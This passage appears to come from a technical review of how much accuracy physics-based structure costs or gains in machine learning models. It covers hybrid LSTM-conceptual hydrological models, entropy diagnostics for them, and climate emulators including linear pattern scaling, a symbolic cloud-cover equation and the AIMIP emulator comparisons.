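- The single bucket has one store and two parameters: k, and a multiplier on evaporation.
- The nonsensical model sends rain and snowmelt straight into the deep groundwater store, then into a shallower store and finally into the soil, which feeds the river.

| Conceptual model | Median NSE with fixed parameters | Median NSE with parameters from an LSTM |
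|---|---|---|
| Realistic (SHM) | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsensical | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (pure LSTM) | – | 0.87 |

With fixed parameters, the realistic model is by far the most accurate of the three. When an LSTM sets the parameters, the single bucket overtakes the realistic model and almost matches the pure LSTM. In 60% of catchments, even the nonsensical hybrid is more accurate than the realistic model with fixed parameters. A hydrologist who used hybrid accuracy to choose between theories of runoff would pick the bucket, which has no separate soil, snow or groundwater. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against comparing conceptual models this way.

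One possible reason for the bucket's lead is its evaporation multiplier, which can range from 0 to 1.5. The multiplier gives the network some control over how much water leaves the catchment, and SHM has no equivalent parameter.

The LSTM kept its advantage when the researchers repeated the test on 60 catchments with little human influence, so reservoirs and water withdrawals do not explain it. All 60 were large enough for daily data to capture their changes in flow. The pure LSTM and the bucket hybrid both scored 0.88, the realistic hybrid 0.87 and the nonsensical hybrid 0.82, while the realistic model with fixed parameters stayed at 0.76.

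The structures had some effect, though mostly a harmful one. The nonsensical hybrid left 0.20 of the variation in flow unexplained, 54% more than the pure LSTM's 0.13. Nearing's referee report on an earlier draft, *Review of HESS Manuscript Titled "To Bucket or not to Bucket?"*, suggested that a bad structure can destroy information while a reasonable one adds none. Conservation of mass also had a visible effect. The realistic hybrid did worse than predicting the mean flow in 44 catchments, compared with three for the LSTM. In 37 of the 44, the realistic model with fixed parameters also did very badly, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation data that a mass-conserving model cannot correct.

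### Named variables are weaker evidence than they look

If accuracy is weak evidence about a model's structure, we can check its internal variables instead. Hybrid models are usually trained only on streamflow, so if a model's soil store follows independent soil-moisture data, the match suggests that the store behaves like soil. Feng and colleagues offered this kind of evidence for evaporation.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared their models' soil stores with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions made by running a physical model on weather records. The realistic hybrid had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, but the single bucket reached 0.82 and the nonsensical model 0.85. Rain and evaporation drive both soil moisture and all three models, so almost any store that fills with rain and empties in dry weather will follow soil moisture.

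An LSTM without any stores does at least as well. *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (Lees, Reece and colleagues, 2022) trained an LSTM to predict flow in the same 669 catchments, then fitted a linear probe that estimates soil moisture as a weighted sum of the network's memory cells, using the same weights for every catchment. The probe's estimates for the two middle soil layers had median correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 with ERA5-Land.

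Their control experiments show that such correlations can be high for uninteresting reasons. When they fitted the probe to memory cells from the wrong catchment, the correlation for the layer between 28 and 100 cm fell only from 0.90 to 0.76, because wet and dry spells tend to affect much of Britain at once. Shifting the network's inputs by 180 days lowered it to 0.63. A correlation of 0.85 should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.76 rather than zero.

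The reference data are also uncertain. ERA5-Land does not directly use soil-moisture measurements, and its surface-layer estimates have a median correlation of only 0.50 with a satellite-based product. When Lees and colleagues fitted a probe to the satellite data instead, the median correlation was 0.64.

A more useful comparison is between the soil store in the realistic hybrid and the same store in SHM with fixed parameters. Their median correlation is 0.96, so in most catchments the soil store behaves much as it would without the network. This is good evidence that the label still applies, though it doesn't show that the store resembles real soil. SHM with fixed parameters also had a correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, so adding the network did not improve the soil-moisture estimate.

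The parameters themselves provide more mixed evidence. In one catchment, they follow the seasons. Soil capacity rises in dry periods, which reduces outflow, and falls in wet ones. In another, most of them fluctuate rapidly, and the hybrid raises the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, about four times the gain in the first catchment. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that the network is compensating for missing processes, since it can affect the predicted flow only through the parameters. They conclude that the realistic structure did not effectively restrict the LSTM, and that the daily parameter changes partly compromised the structure's physical meaning.

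### Measuring the network's activity

A perfect conceptual model would need no daily adjustment. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this idea into a measurement. They ask how much the network's internal activity varies when it has to work through a given structure, using differential entropy:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of a variable's values. If a variable is spread evenly over a range of width w, its entropy is log w. A width of 1 gives an entropy of 0, and a width of 0.1 gives about −2.3 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A nearly constant variable has a very negative entropy.

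Their first attempt measured the entropy of the conceptual model's parameters, with each parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This made it hard to compare models with different numbers of parameters. For example, adding a useless parameter that varies independently of the others and stays within a range of 0.01 lowers the total entropy by about 4.6 nats. The useless parameter therefore makes the model appear to need less adjustment.

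They solved this by measuring the LSTM instead, in four steps:

1. Train every hybrid with an LSTM of the same size.
2. Run each one over the test period and record the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers that it passes to its output layer. If there are 64 of them, each day becomes one point in a 64-dimensional space.
3. Estimate the entropy of this cloud of points from the distance between each point and its near neighbours. Tightly packed points mean low entropy. The method makes no assumption about the cloud's shape.
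4. Compare the result with that of a pure LSTM of the same size. Lower entropy suggests that the structure makes the prediction task easier, and higher entropy suggests that it makes it harder.

The researchers tested the measure on artificial river flows whose true equations they knew. They generated the flows from real weather in five British catchments, using a one-store model whose outflow is S^β/k, with β set to 1.2, k to 24 and the multiplier on evaporation to 0.8. They then trained an LSTM with various structures to reproduce the flows.

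| Structure attached to the LSTM | What happened to the parameters | Entropy compared with a pure LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| The true model | Almost constant, at the true values | Lower |
| The true model with an unnecessary threshold | Almost constant, with the threshold at zero | Lower |
| One store with the wrong outflow formula | k rose at low flow and fell at high flow | Higher |
| Two stores with the wrong outflow formula | Both values of k varied in the same way | Highest |

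All these models fitted the flows almost perfectly, so their accuracy could not identify the true one, but their entropy ranked them correctly. The first two rows are also among the best evidence for hybrids, because the network left a correct structure unchanged and removed a part that the true system lacked. But the artificial flows contained no measurement error, which makes the true parameters much easier to find than they would be in a real catchment.

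### Results on real rivers

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues then applied the measure to retrained versions of the earlier hybrids in 671 British catchments.

| Model | Median entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Pure LSTM | −151.2 |
| Nonsensical hybrid | −128.2 |
| Realistic hybrid | −113.1 |
| Single-bucket hybrid | −111.0 |

The 38-nat entropy gap between the pure LSTM and the realistic hybrid is equivalent to stretching the range of each of the 64 hidden states by a factor of 1.8. The pure LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments, so none of the three structures made the task easier in those catchments. The realistic hybrid had the lowest entropy in only eight catchments. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the artificial ones because the models were not equally accurate.

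The researchers plotted the nonsensical hybrid's stores and parameters in one catchment, number 73014, and found that the network had switched off parts of the prescribed structure. This explains the hybrid's low entropy, which is therefore not evidence in favour of the nonsensical structure.

The soil store is the clearest case. As in HBV, the soil passes on a fraction (S/FC)^β of the incoming water. If the network sets the capacity FC equal to the water content S, the fraction becomes 100%, whatever β is. In the nonsensical hybrid, the capacity followed the soil's water content from day to day, so any additional water went straight through. The network also adjusted the groundwater store's k to keep the amount of water there nearly constant. The hybrid in effect became a single store with a delay, which is a more sensible model than the one the researchers had prescribed.

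The realistic hybrid changed in a similar way in the same catchment. It did not use the groundwater store and controlled the flow mainly through the fast-draining store. Nobody would have noticed this from its predictions, which were only slightly better than those of SHM with fixed parameters. A user could have read the amount of water in the groundwater store every day without realising that it did not affect the prediction.

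The nonsensical structure had low entropy because it was easy to convert into something useful, whereas the single bucket was simple but wrong and hard to work around. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore treat low entropy as evidence for a structure only if its parameters also stay steady.

In a further test, the researchers let only SHM's β vary and kept its other seven parameters fixed. This hybrid was slightly more accurate than fully fixed SHM, and its entropy was higher than with all eight parameters free. The researchers plausibly explain that the LSTM now had to correct the whole model through one parameter. But the model with seven fixed parameters is also closer to the structure its designers intended, so entropy is better at detecting a mismatch between a structure and the data than at measuring how much of the structure has survived.

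An anonymous referee objected that low entropy does not prove a structure correct, nor high entropy prove it wrong, and asked for tests against variables other than streamflow. *Author's response*, the published reply, defends entropy as one diagnostic among several and gives two catchments where the structure does appear to help. In both, the equations were already accurate before the network adjusted anything. In catchment 85001, SHM scored 0.900 with fixed parameters and 0.923 as a hybrid, and the hybrid's entropy was 14 nats below the pure LSTM's. In catchment 94001, the scores were 0.926 and 0.957, and the hybrid's entropy was 7 nats below the LSTM's.

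### Fixing the parameters

The most direct remedy is to stop the network from changing parameters over time. *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* (Poudel and Steinschneider, 2026) tests how much accuracy is lost by doing this in 531 US catchments. The simpler network receives 30 catchment attributes and no weather data, and gives each catchment one fixed set of HBV parameters. It is compared with an LSTM that also receives a year of weather data. During training, the LSTM can give the same catchment different parameters for different periods, but in the main test it also uses a single set for each catchment.

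They also compared a single copy of HBV with the sixteen-copy average that Feng and colleagues use, and left a fifth of the catchments out of training to see how well the models would do on rivers without flow records.

| Network that sets the parameters | Copies of HBV | Median NSE, same catchments in other years | Median NSE, new catchments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
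| LSTM | 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Simple network | 16 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LSTM | 16 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The LSTM is better with one copy of HBV, but the simple network matches it with sixteen, so fixed parameters do not reduce accuracy in this comparison. Compared with a hybrid whose parameters actually change daily, they lower accuracy by about 0.02, the amount Feng and colleagues gained from those changes.

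Poudel and Steinschneider also examined how much the LSTM's parameters varied between training periods. In most catchments they hardly changed. In a few they rose and fell with the seasons, which could easily be mistaken for a discovery about how those catchments work. But letting the parameters vary during the test as well did not improve predictions, even in the 20 catchments with the most variation. The researchers suspect that the cycles reflect *equifinality*, meaning that different parameter sets fit the data equally well.

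Two stores in a row illustrate equifinality. Suppose water stays in the upper store for 5 days on average and in the lower one for 20 days, and each store's outflow is proportional to its contents. Swapping the two times leaves the flow into the river unchanged, but at an average flow of 2 mm a day, the upper store holds 10 mm before the swap and 40 mm after. Streamflow data alone cannot show which is right. Fixed parameters give hydrologists one set of values per catchment to test against other measurements, but they do not remove this problem.

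The sixteen copies are a bigger obstacle to interpretation. Training rewards only the accuracy of the average, so no individual copy has to behave like a real catchment. Poudel and Steinschneider compare the result to a random forest, which predicts accurately by averaging many weak models, and say it's unclear whether the improvement over a single copy has any physical basis.

### Do the parameters reflect the land?

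In a hybrid with fixed parameters, a network converts a catchment's attributes, such as its soil, slope and vegetation, into parameters such as soil capacity. To test whether this conversion explains why catchments differ, Poudel and Steinschneider changed the network's inputs. In one experiment they supplied only each catchment's latitude and longitude. In another they shuffled the attributes, so that each catchment was given all 30 values from another catchment. The scores below are median NSEs for averages of sixteen copies.

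| Information about the catchment | Simple network, other years | Simple network, new catchments | LSTM, other years | LSTM, new catchments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 attributes | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Latitude and longitude | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The network performs about as well on new catchments when it is given a pair of coordinates instead of 30 attributes of the land. Even with the wrong attributes, it performs nearly as well on known catchments in other years. Poudel and Steinschneider suggest that the network uses attributes in two ways. The attributes indicate roughly where a new catchment is, so the network can give it parameters like those of its neighbours. They also serve as a unique label that lets the network identify a catchment from training.

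The results weaken any claim that the network has learned how clay or forest affects runoff, though they do not rule out some physical learning. Climate, soil and vegetation all vary with location, and the US data cover the country densely enough for nearby catchments to be informative. The same doubt applies to the network that sets CaRT+'s parameters. Felling a forest does not change a catchment's coordinates, so a network that mainly uses attributes to work out location has no sound basis for changing the parameters.

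### What hybrids still offer

In their review of *When physics gets in the way* (2026), Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang argued that comparing a hybrid with a pure LSTM reverses the hybrid's purpose. Hydrologists usually add a network to find better parameters for a physical model, and many would value the physical constraints even if predictions did not improve. By that standard, the British experiments look better for hybrids. The LSTM raised the realistic model's NSE from 0.76 to 0.84, and the model's soil store still behaved as designed in most catchments.

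Hybrids also supply named variables without extra training. A probe has to learn from examples of the variable it estimates, so it cannot be fitted where nobody has soil-moisture data, whereas a hybrid's soil store gives a value in millimetres without that data. This advantage is limited, because a linear probe may need only a few examples and someone still has to check that the store represents soil moisture. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, call it "risky at best" to claim interpretability merely because a modeller prescribed a structure.

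Other fields have tried to limit the network during training. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) reviews methods that restrict the flexibility of the neural part so that it does not dominate the physical part. It also shows that the simple hybrids it studies are unidentifiable, meaning that data alone cannot determine their internal values. *OrthoReg* (2026) describes APHYNITY, a method that adds a neural correction to a physical equation and looks for the smallest correction that fits the data. This works when the physical equation has a fixed form. If training must also discover the equation, the equation and the correction can overlap, and the model needs a separate mechanism to keep them apart. A hydrological version might penalise day-to-day changes in parameters, so that the network varies them only where this substantially improves predictions.

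### How to check that a constraint binds

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues recommend plotting the parameters over time, comparing the network's entropy with that of a pure LSTM, and interpreting the two results together. The other experiments supply several more tests:

1. Compare the conceptual model with fixed parameters, the hybrid and a pure LSTM on the same data. If the fixed model is nearly as accurate as the hybrid, the equations account for most of the prediction.
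2. Replace the structure with a single bucket and then with a nonsensical arrangement, retraining each time. If accuracy barely changes, it is not evidence for the original structure.
3. Fix the time-varying parameters, first one at a time and then all together, and retrain. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model relies on daily adjustments.
4. Plot every parameter and store. Warning signs include a capacity that follows the store's contents, a store whose level never changes and a parameter that stays at the edge of its permitted range.
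5. Measure the entropy of the hidden states against a pure LSTM of the same size and similar accuracy. High entropy suggests that the structure fits the data badly. Low entropy is reassuring only if the parameters are also steady.
6. Compare the named variables with independent measurements, and do the same for the nonsensical hybrid. A good match supports the label only if it is clearly better than the nonsensical model's match.
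7. Shuffle the attributes between catchments and retrain. If predictions for known catchments remain accurate, their accuracy is not evidence that the network has learned how the land affects the river.

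## What do simple or constrained models cost in climate emulation?

A climate model divides the planet into a grid and calculates how air, water and heat move through it. This is slow and expensive. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* that running one 250-year emissions pathway five times can cost about $325,000 in cloud computing. Researchers therefore train emulators, fast models that reproduce the output of slow ones.

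How much accuracy a readable model loses depends heavily on what the emulator does. Some emulators predict how the climate of each place responds to a century of emissions, and for this a pair of straight-line fits often beats neural networks. Others replace a single process inside a climate model, such as cloud formation. The best short equation for cloud cover is clearly less accurate than a neural network. Still others simulate the whole atmosphere step by step, and people can read very little of any of these.

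### Predicting the response to emissions

Linear pattern scaling, which climate scientists have used since about 1990, consists of two regressions:

global warming = a × cumulative CO₂ emissions + b

local change = c × global warming + d

The values of a and b apply to the whole planet, while every grid cell has its own c and d. The local change can be in temperature, rainfall or any other variable.

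In an illustrative example with both intercepts (b and d) set to zero, the planet warms by 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂, and an Arctic grid cell warms by 2.5 °C for every degree of global warming. After 4,000 billion tonnes, the planet is 1.8 °C warmer and the cell is 4.5 °C warmer. If the cell's precipitation rises by 0.1 mm a day per degree of global warming, the cell gets an extra 0.18 mm a day.

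On a grid of 96 by 144 cells, the method has about 27,700 parameters for each variable, about three times as many as the cloud-cover network's 9,345. The linear method is still far easier to interpret, because each prediction uses only four numbers, each with a plain meaning.

Lütjens and colleagues tested linear pattern scaling on ClimateBench, a public benchmark built from runs of a Norwegian climate model. Emulators train on six emissions scenarios and then predict the climate of 2080–2100 in a seventh, which has intermediate emissions. The available inputs are cumulative CO₂, methane, and maps of sulphur dioxide and soot emissions, but linear pattern scaling uses only the CO₂. The main comparison was with ClimaX, a neural network with 108 million parameters that other researchers had cited as the most accurate emulator on the benchmark.

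The scores below compare 21-year averages in each grid cell. They are errors divided by the size of the average global change, so lower is better.

| Variable | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX | Accuracy cost of the linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.0786 | 0.085 | −8% |
| Precipitation | 1.87 | 2.19 | −15% |
| Heavy precipitation | 2.25 | 2.68 | −16% |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 | +20% |

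The linear method does better on three of the four variables. But ClimateBench also scores yearly global averages and a weighted total, and each method does better on six of the twelve scores.

The temperature result is unsurprising, since local temperature rises almost in proportion to cumulative emissions. Precipitation has a more complicated relationship with warming, so a flexible network should have had an advantage there. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that noise in the benchmark was hiding that advantage.

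### Why noisy targets favour simple models

Two runs of a climate model with the same emissions but slightly different starting weather have wet and dry decades at different times. No emulator can predict these fluctuations from emissions. Averaging several runs divides the variance of the fluctuations by the number of runs. ClimateBench averages only three runs per scenario, so a third of the variance remains.

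Some of the fluctuations last for decades, which makes them easy to mistake for a response to emissions. Unlike a straight line, a network is flexible enough to fit them. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, the line has a larger approximation error and the network a larger estimation error.

Lütjens and colleagues tested this explanation using a German climate model with 50 runs per scenario. They trained linear pattern scaling and a neural network on averages of 1 to 50 runs and scored both against the average of all 50. For precipitation, the linear method was better with three runs, the two were about equal with six, and the network was better with more than six. For temperature, the linear method was better regardless of the number of runs.

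| Error when trained on 50 runs | Linear pattern scaling | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0.099 | 0.135 |
| Precipitation (mm per day) | 0.0785 | 0.0748 |

The linear method is therefore about 5% less accurate than the network for precipitation, but the difference only appears once the data are clean enough. The network was also more accurate on some random sets of three runs, so ClimateBench might have ranked the methods differently if its three runs had contained different weather.

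This experiment used a much smaller network than ClimaX, with 485,000 parameters, that combines image-processing layers with an LSTM. The researchers copied its settings from an earlier paper without tuning them, which may have limited its performance. But they also stopped its training when the error on the test data stopped improving, which gave it an unfair advantage. A better network might narrow or reverse the gap for temperature.

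They also repeated the experiment on artificial data with a known, curved response to emissions. This time they tuned the network and used separate validation data to limit overfitting. The straight line still had the lower error with two runs, but the network did better with about three. These standard precautions did not stop the network from fitting slow fluctuations.

Linear pattern scaling has known failures that ClimateBench barely tests:

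- *Aerosols.* Sulphur dioxide and soot affect the climate most strongly near where people emit them, but the formula takes only global CO₂. This probably explains ClimaX's lead on the difference between day and night temperatures, which aerosols strongly influence.
- *Overshoot.* In some scenarios, people remove CO₂ from the air after temperatures peak. The formula gives the same local climate for the same cumulative emissions on the way up and on the way down, although oceans and ice respond slowly and may not have returned to their earlier state.
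- *Abrupt changes and short events.* A straight line cannot represent a sudden transition, and the method is also weak for daily statistics and some extremes.

The benchmark's test scenario lies between its training scenarios, where a linear model is least likely to fail. The linear model's accuracy advantage therefore applies to long-term averages under fairly ordinary emissions pathways. A planner who wants to know the effect of reducing one region's air pollution needs a different emulator.

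### Making a network conserve energy and water

Climate models cannot resolve individual storms, so they need rules for the combined effect of the storms in each grid cell. A neural network can learn such a rule from a finer simulation. But if the rule creates a little energy at every time step, the error can build up over decades and exceed the warming the model is supposed to predict.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, solved this by letting the network predict only some of the outputs. Their emulator takes 304 numbers describing a column of air and returns 216, such as the heating and the change in water vapour at each height. Four conservation laws, for energy, water and two kinds of radiation, connect these numbers. The network predicts 212 outputs, and fixed final layers calculate the other four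 from these laws.

Suppose evaporation adds 4 mm of water to a column of air. The network predicts that 6 mm falls as rain and that the upper layers lose 1.5 mm. The column must lose 2 mm in total, so the fixed layer sets the loss from the lowest layer to 0.5 mm. The training error includes this calculated value, so the network learns to make predictions that keep it accurate too.

The constrained network's mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's, and it violated the conservation laws by only about a billionth of a percent. The researchers also tried a common alternative, adding a penalty for violations to the training error. This always reduced accuracy as conservation improved, and the laws never held exactly.

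Beucler and colleagues attribute the 3% loss in accuracy to harder training and to larger errors in the four calculated outputs, which they could reduce by giving those outputs more weight. The constraint itself should exclude no good model, because the storm simulation obeys its conservation laws. In hydrology, by contrast, the mass-conserving LSTM loses accuracy because the rainfall records contain errors.

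Conservation also improved some predictions. The constrained network was the most accurate at predicting the total heating and moistening of a column, the quantity that appears in the energy law. It was not consistently better at predicting the individual parts of that total, since errors at different heights can cancel when summed. Conservation did not guarantee good predictions in a warmer climate, a problem researchers have since tackled by rescaling the inputs. The network's roughly 1.3 million parameters remain opaque.

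### An equation for cloud cover

The ten-parameter cloud equation is readable in a way that the constrained network is not. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, found it by symbolic regression on simulations with a grid of about 2.5 km, averaged to the 80 km grid of a typical climate model. It adds three terms:

cloud fraction = H + G + W

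H = 0.4435 + 1.1593r − 0.0145t + 2.03r² + 0.00066t²r

G = 585³ × (g + 0.003) × g²

W = −1 / (water/1.157 + ice/0.307 + 1.06)

Here r is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.6025, t is the temperature minus its average of 257.06 K (about −16 °C), and g is the change in relative humidity per metre of height. Cloud water and ice are in milligrams per kilogram of air. If there is no cloud water or ice, the cloud fraction is zero. Otherwise, results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1.

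Suppose air is at the average temperature with 80% relative humidity, no change in humidity with height, and 10 mg of cloud water per kilogram. H is 0.75, G is 0 and W is −0.10, so clouds cover 65% of the grid cell. If the air is 10 °C warmer and everything else is the same, the cover is 52%. At the original temperature, replacing the water with the same amount of ice raises the cover from 65% to 72%.

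The stronger effect of ice surprised the researchers, because the fine simulation counts a small grid cell as cloudy when its combined water and ice pass a fixed threshold. They traced the difference to how water and ice are distributed. High concentrations of ice are rare, so a given average amount of ice is usually spread thinly over many small cells.

The G term represents low clouds over the ocean, which often sit beneath a layer of much drier air. It adds 0.8 to the cloud fraction when relative humidity falls by 20 percentage points over 100 metres. The existing rule in the German climate model handles these clouds by artificially raising the humidity over the sea.

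Being able to read the equation also helped the researchers correct it. They calculated where its slope with respect to humidity is negative and found that in about 1% of cases the equation would predict more cloud for drier air. They fixed this by setting a lower limit on the equation's humidity input. Their most accurate neural network makes a similar mistake when relative humidity is above 95%, but they saw no comparably easy way to fix it.

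### The equation's accuracy cost

Grundner and colleagues' figures show a substantial gap between the equation's performance and that of neural networks, although they describe the two as comparable. The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

| Model | Number of inputs or terms | Error (percentage points of cloud cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear formula | Up to 10 | 15.8 |
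| Best polynomial | Up to 10 | 13.8 |
| Ten-parameter equation | 5 | 10.2 |
| Neural network | 10 | 5.9 |
| Neural network using the whole column of air | 163 | 5.8 |
| Neural network | 24 | 5.5 |

The equation's mean squared error is 3.4 times that of the best network, partly because the network has more inputs. A network with the same five inputs as the equation leaves 3.8% of the variation in cloud cover unexplained, while the equation leaves 6.0%. Even a network with four inputs is slightly more accurate than the equation. Most of the loss relative to the five-input network therefore comes from the equation's form, particularly for thin, high clouds, which the equation tends to underestimate.

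By this measure, the equation loses more accuracy than any structured hydrological model in Xia's comparison, including the old HBV. It is also much simpler than CaRT+, which needs 35 parameters for each catchment. Whether an error of 10 points instead of 5.5 matters depends on how the rest of the climate model uses the prediction.

The equation adapts to a new dataset better than the networks when there is very little data for retuning. Grundner and colleagues retuned each model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. When they used one column of air at one moment, the equation had a median squared error of 148, compared with 200 for the best networks. When they used 32 moments from the same year, the networks again had lower error.

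In the later study by Beucler and colleagues, polynomials fill part of the gap between the three-parameter linear formula and the neural networks on the Pareto front for cloud cover. Polynomials that also satisfy the condition "no water or ice, no cloud" have less than half the mean squared error of the existing rule. The researchers used neural networks to select the equation's five inputs because symbolic regression works poorly with many variables.

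In the same study, one front has no readable model at its accurate end. The models on this front predict how much sunlight heats the air at 127 heights. In clear skies, even linear regression gives credible results. With several layers of cloud, light scatters up and down between them, and the simple models fail. The researchers found that a recurrent network that passes information both up and down can rival networks with ten times as many parameters. The network can be smaller because its structure resembles the physics, but nobody can read its calculation as a formula.

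### Running the equation inside a climate model

A rule that performs well on stored data can still fail inside a climate model, where its errors change the weather it receives as input at the next step. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) put the equation into ICON-A, the atmospheric part of the German climate model. At first, the simulated amounts of sunlight and heat leaving the planet were far from observations, because the rest of the model had been tuned for the old cloud rule.

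The researchers therefore retuned 24 parameters with an automatic search. The search began with two-day simulations and moved on to runs of a week, a month and a year, so that the short runs could rule out most bad settings. They then simulated 1979–1999 and compared the result with observations. They also tuned the original model automatically, which makes the comparison fairer.

The equation reduced the error in average cloud cover by 15.4% globally and by 76% over the Southern Ocean, where the old rule produced far too little cloud. But it added to the excess cloud that the original model already had over Canada and Greenland. The global error in reflected sunlight fell only slightly.

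In another run with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, the model remained stable and total cloud cover fell by 1.65%. High clouds rose and low clouds became rarer outside the polar regions, consistent with physical theory and other climate models. No observations exist to check the exact amounts.

These results show that a readable equation can improve on the existing rule in a working climate model without requiring more computation. They do not show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because Grundner and colleagues did not run a neural network for cloud cover in the same climate model. The network had lower error on stored data. That advantage might carry over to the climate model, or retuning and errors elsewhere in the model might erase it.

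### Simulating the whole atmosphere

Emulators of the whole atmosphere start from the current temperature, humidity and winds around the globe and predict the next state, usually a few hours later. They then use that prediction as the next input, and can continue for simulated decades.

NeuralGCM, from Google, has a physical core that solves the equations of fluid motion. A neural network adds the effects of what the core leaves out, including clouds and turbulence. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural network for the entire time step. Fixed corrections then keep the global amounts of dry air and water consistent, but no part of the model solves the equations of motion.

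*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared new versions of both with purely learned emulators under common rules. Modellers trained their emulators on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and kept 2015–2024 for testing, except for one group whose training data ran to mid-2016. Each emulator received observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice and had to simulate the weather above them. The rules excluded CO₂ as an input because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when events such as El Niños happened.

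Most of the emulators reproduced the average climate more accurately than the conventional climate model in the comparison. They differed much more in how well they reproduced global warming. The table combines these results with the analysis of warming over land in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026).

| Emulator | Physics built in | Land warming, 1981–2014 | Global warming, 2015–2024 |
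|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Equations of motion | Close to ERA5 | Close to ERA5 |
| ACE2.1 | Conservation corrections | Very weak | Too little |
| ArchesWeather | None | Similar to physical models, but with sudden jumps | Close to ERA5 |
| DLESyM | None | Too weak | Close to ERA5 |
| cBottle-1.3 | None | Similar to physical models | Too little |
| MD-1.5 | None | Slight cooling | Too little |

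NeuralGCM has the best record in the table. Baxter and colleagues found that its response to ocean temperatures most closely matched that of physics-based models, and they suggest that its core carries warmth from the sea to the land as the real atmosphere does. ACE2.1 obeys conservation laws but still misses most of the warming, so obeying those laws is not enough to reproduce it. ArchesWeather does well without built-in physics, although its land temperatures jump at a random time between 1981 and 1994, and the jumps account for part of its apparent warming.

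The comparison does not isolate the physical core's effect on accuracy, because the emulators also differ in resolution, training method and treatment of land, any of which could explain the results. A controlled test would train the same network with and without the core. The core also doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) used a version of NeuralGCM that holds the planet's average surface pressure fixed, to keep all 37 runs stable for more than 40 years.

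Training error is a poor guide to which emulator will simulate the climate well. Most emulators learn to predict only hours or days ahead, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that a lower error over such short periods does not guarantee a more accurate simulated climate.

### Right for the wrong reason

An emulator can also reproduce past warming without having learned what caused it. Baxter and colleagues tested this with the earlier version of ACE2, which does receive CO₂ as an input. In 37 simulations with the observed rise in CO₂, it matched the warming over land well. When they repeated the simulations with the same rising ocean temperatures but constant CO₂, the land warming disappeared.

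In physics-based models, most of the land warming comes by way of the ocean. When modellers hold CO₂ and other outside influences at preindustrial levels but let the ocean warm as observed, the land still warms by 0.60 °C over the 34 years, compared with 0.90 °C in the full simulations. In ACE2, the warming came from CO₂ instead. CO₂ and ocean temperature rise together in the training data, so training on short-range prediction error did little to separate their effects.

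Leaving out CO₂ creates the opposite problem. Rising CO₂ and changes in ozone cool the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Most of the emulators in the comparison reproduce this cooling although they receive neither as input. They must have learned to associate the cooling with something else, such as warmer seas, and that association would fail in a future where CO₂ and sea temperatures no longer rise together.

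Researchers could not have found these mistakes by checking accuracy on past data or by inspecting the networks. ACE2 has names and units only for its inputs and outputs, not for the calculation between them. NeuralGCM is somewhat easier to examine, because a scientist can read the equations in its core and separate the core's contribution to each step from the network's. The newest version also calculates rainfall from a water budget, much as the fixed layers of Beucler and colleagues do. But a single network module supplies all the remaining physics, so scientists can't look up separate rules for clouds and sunlight as they can in a conventional climate model. They need post hoc methods to understand such a module, and some researchers have begun to use language-model agents to map an emulator's weights.

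Climate scientists have been slow to adopt even accurate emulators. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, examined the 60 papers that had cited the emulator ACE2 by mid-June 2026 and found only two that used it to produce new knowledge about the climate. They attribute the low use of emulators partly to doubts about their physical basis and partly to practical obstacles, such as limited access and a lack of specialist knowledge.

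## Does built-in physics still pay in molecular modelling as data grow?

Molecular modelling offers a cleaner test of built-in physics than the climate emulators, which differ in too many ways to show how much their physics helps. The laws hold exactly for the quantity the molecular models predict, the training data contain very little noise, and researchers have trained networks with and without these laws built in on more than 100 million examples.

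An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a set of atoms from their positions and chemical elements. The force on each atom is minus the gradient of this energy, so it points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy fastest. In *molecular dynamics*, a computer uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, then recalculates the forces and repeats, often millions of times. A computer can also move the atoms to lower the energy until the forces vanish, which gives a stable structure.

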